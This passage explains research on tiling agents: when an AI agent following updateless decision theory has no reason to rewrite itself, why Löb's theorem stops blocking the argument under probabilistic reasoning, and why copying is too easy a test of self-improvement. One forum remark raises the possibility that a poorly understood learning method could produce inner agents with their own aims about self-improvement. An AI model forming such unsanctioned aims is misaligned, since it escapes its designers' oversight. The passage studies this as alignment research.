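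This definition also applies where there is no formal theory to inspect. If people trust an AI in this sense, they don't want to change its decisions, which is one way to state the aim of alignment. An AI that trusts people in the same sense doesn't want to interfere when they try to modify it.

Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to each observation separately. If π(o) is the agent's response to observation o, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

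E(u | π(o) = a)

where u is utility and E is the average according to the agent's original beliefs, before it saw o. The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses responses to all possible observations at once, as a single policy.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice but with a label showing which try it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 chooses green twice. But if a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other try, it expects 0.8 × $5 = $4 from red and only 0.2 × $10 = $2 from green. It therefore presses red, and the same reasoning leads it to press red on the other try.

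### What the theorems prove

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. The first concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour, and so the same utility, without the rewrite. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Trust is trivial here because the agent makes every decision in one calculation and never has to rely on a later one.

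UDT 1.0 leaves decisions for later, but in the button problem it would choose to rewire itself to press green on the second try. A theorem about it therefore needs to rule out coordination failures. The second theorem assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions will also look at least as good by itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good.

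Their third theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot install a further rewrite.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a later response is worth the same as pretending to force it and giving that response anyway.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.
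- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of a present and a later action.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best combination" as from the best combination spelled out.

Fairness implies that a rewrite is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later one. Faith in joint argmax means that the agent expects to get the value of that combination if its later self picks the later action in it. The coordination assumption implies that UDT 1.0 will pick that action, and the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0. The agent therefore expects to do at least as well without a rewrite.

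Each part of this argument has a rough counterpart in the 2013 model:

| | 2013 model | UDT 1.0 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A yes-or-no goal G | A utility u, which comes in degrees |
| Rule for acting | Act only on a proof of "∅ or G" | Take the action with the highest expected utility |
| Successor | Any machine the parent can build | The same agent at a later decision, with at most one response changed |
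| Knowledge of the successor | The design premise | Knowledge of the decision procedure |
| Trust in its reasoning | The soundness schema for its theory | Faith in joint argmax |
| Harmless default | ∅ | None |
| Conclusion | The outcome will be ∅ or G | No rewrite looks strictly better |

The two conclusions give different kinds of assurance. If a 2013 agent's axioms are true, it never leaves the wrong numbers in the registers. A UDT agent that was mistakenly 99 per cent sure that (4, 4) was right would write those numbers and lose $1000. The theorem would still hold, because the agent had no reason beforehand to prefer a different version of itself.

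### Why Löb's theorem no longer blocks the argument

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, in April 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose □φ means "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 0.99". Löb's proof repeatedly uses the rule that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. But an agent that gives φ → ψ and φ a probability of 0.99 each may give ψ only 0.98. These errors add up as the rule is reused, so the proof fails.

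Removing the obstacle does not establish trust, and Armstrong gave no tiling result. The 2025 theorem gets trust by assuming faith in joint argmax, which Demski and colleagues consider a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's probabilistic reflection could make those expectations consistent, but computing it is infeasible.

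In a forum discussion of this research, one researcher said they had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and relied on solutions that looked less suspicious. It also seemed better to prove properties of the whole system than to prove that every action is safe. Another participant asked whether designers could avoid much of the problem by keeping an AI's learning method fixed while everything else improved. The reply was that a learning method people don't fully understand might produce agents inside the AI with their own views on self-improvement.

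### Agents that are still thinking

Demski and colleagues hope to replace the ideal reasoner with a logical inductor, but a logical inductor's first beliefs are almost arbitrary. UDT would have the agent keep commitments based on those beliefs, even after it had thought further.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show what they want instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor bases its payment on what the agent would do after these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. A UDT agent learns from evidence unless it has a reason not to, and they want it to treat the results of its own thinking the same way. They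 conjecture that extra conditions on a logical inductor would achieve this, but have not yet proved it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up manuscript circulating by June 2026, weakens the most doubtful assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is slightly off, the error does not grow in the proof, so a rewrite can look better by at most the size of that error. The manuscript also argues that the average error falls to zero for agents that learn from rewards over many rounds.

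An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making mistakes. An agent that makes an error of 0.5 on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made 100 errors after 10,000 rounds, but its average error is 0.005. A low average is less reassuring for rewrites than for ordinary bets, because a single bad rewrite may be permanent. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, since it never sees all the consequences.

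The manuscript's main version also requires the agent's present choice to carry no information about its later one. It gives an example with two present actions and two later ones:

| Present action | With the first later action | With the second later action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better whatever happens later. But if choosing A is a sign that the agent will take the second later action, and choosing B is a sign that it will take the first, A looks worth 0.2 and B 0.8. The manuscript proposes either a weaker condition that no longer guarantees the best overall result, or a requirement that the agent explore. Even then, it assumes that the agent's estimates come to match its actual rewards.

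### Copying is too easy a test

These theorems show that an agent has no reason to change, but designers usually want successors that are better than their parents. Participants in another online discussion found that even an agent that relies on proof can approve copies of itself without solving the original problem.

Their toy problem lasts a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the agent has to say what a program returns and name a successor for the next round. It has too little time to run the program, but more than enough to find a proof in PA of its output. The score is the number of correct answers. The questions get harder, so the first agent can't solve them all in advance.

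The proposed agent, A, at first ignores the question and spends a short time reasoning in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It looks for a program B that it can prove would get the best score if every copy of A handed its work over to B. It finds a B that searches for a proof in PA, returns the answer and names A as the successor. With ten rounds, A can prove that this B scores ten. The extra axiom is enough because running a program to the end would give a proof in PA of what it returns, so a PA proof of any other answer would make PA inconsistent.

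Every agent in the sequence uses the same theory, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. A needs the extra axiom only to choose B, and that short calculation gives the same result in every round because it doesn't depend on the question. Each copy can therefore predict what the next will do with the axiom, and has to trust the next copy's reasoning only in PA.

The agent's inventor called this cheating. A could just as well delete the code that chooses B and appoint a B that reproduces itself. A would also approve some small changes, such as removing an inefficiency that provably has no effect on the choice of B. But a successor that used the extra axiom in ways A couldn't predict would bring back the problem of trust. The participants concluded that a good test should require real self-improvement as well as self-reproduction, though nobody knew how to formalize that requirement.

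Such a test can't require an agent to recognize every improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that must eventually accept or reject every proposed replacement for a program. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. Someone proposes a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either accept a program that is no better or reject an improvement.

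A verifier with a sound theory and a time limit would reject this replacement and miss the improvement, which the 2013 rule allows. Moser and colleagues show that the difficulty remains if the gate may err up to a third of the time, or if it only has to find one improvement among many proposals. The gate can succeed if it judges each of a finite list of proposals by a test of limited length. But they construct a series of updates in which each one raises the test score while lowering the true score. A test for tiling agents would therefore have to specify which improvements an agent should be able to recognize, and measure them by something better than a short trial.

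### Changing the logic

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* keeps formal logic but removes one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. In its two logics, an agent that believes φ need not believe that it believes φ, and an agent that knows φ need not know that it knows φ. For example, an agent might believe that the registers hold 2 and 6 without any belief about whether it believes this. In the stronger logic, an agent can't believe φ while believing that it doesn't know φ. The weaker logic only prevents an agent from believing φ while knowing that it doesn't know φ.

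A 2013 agent can't give up this inference so easily, because its box stands for provability in a theory like PA, which proves □φ → □□φ. To give it up, the agent would need a notion of belief separate from proof.

Avoiding Löb's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the proposed logics are consistent. Both keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, and the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know L, which is L. By the rule, the agent then knows L, which is a contradiction. This is the knower paradox, and it does not use the inference that the paper gives up. If an agent can form such sentences about its own knowledge, its logic would also need a weaker version of the axiom or the rule.
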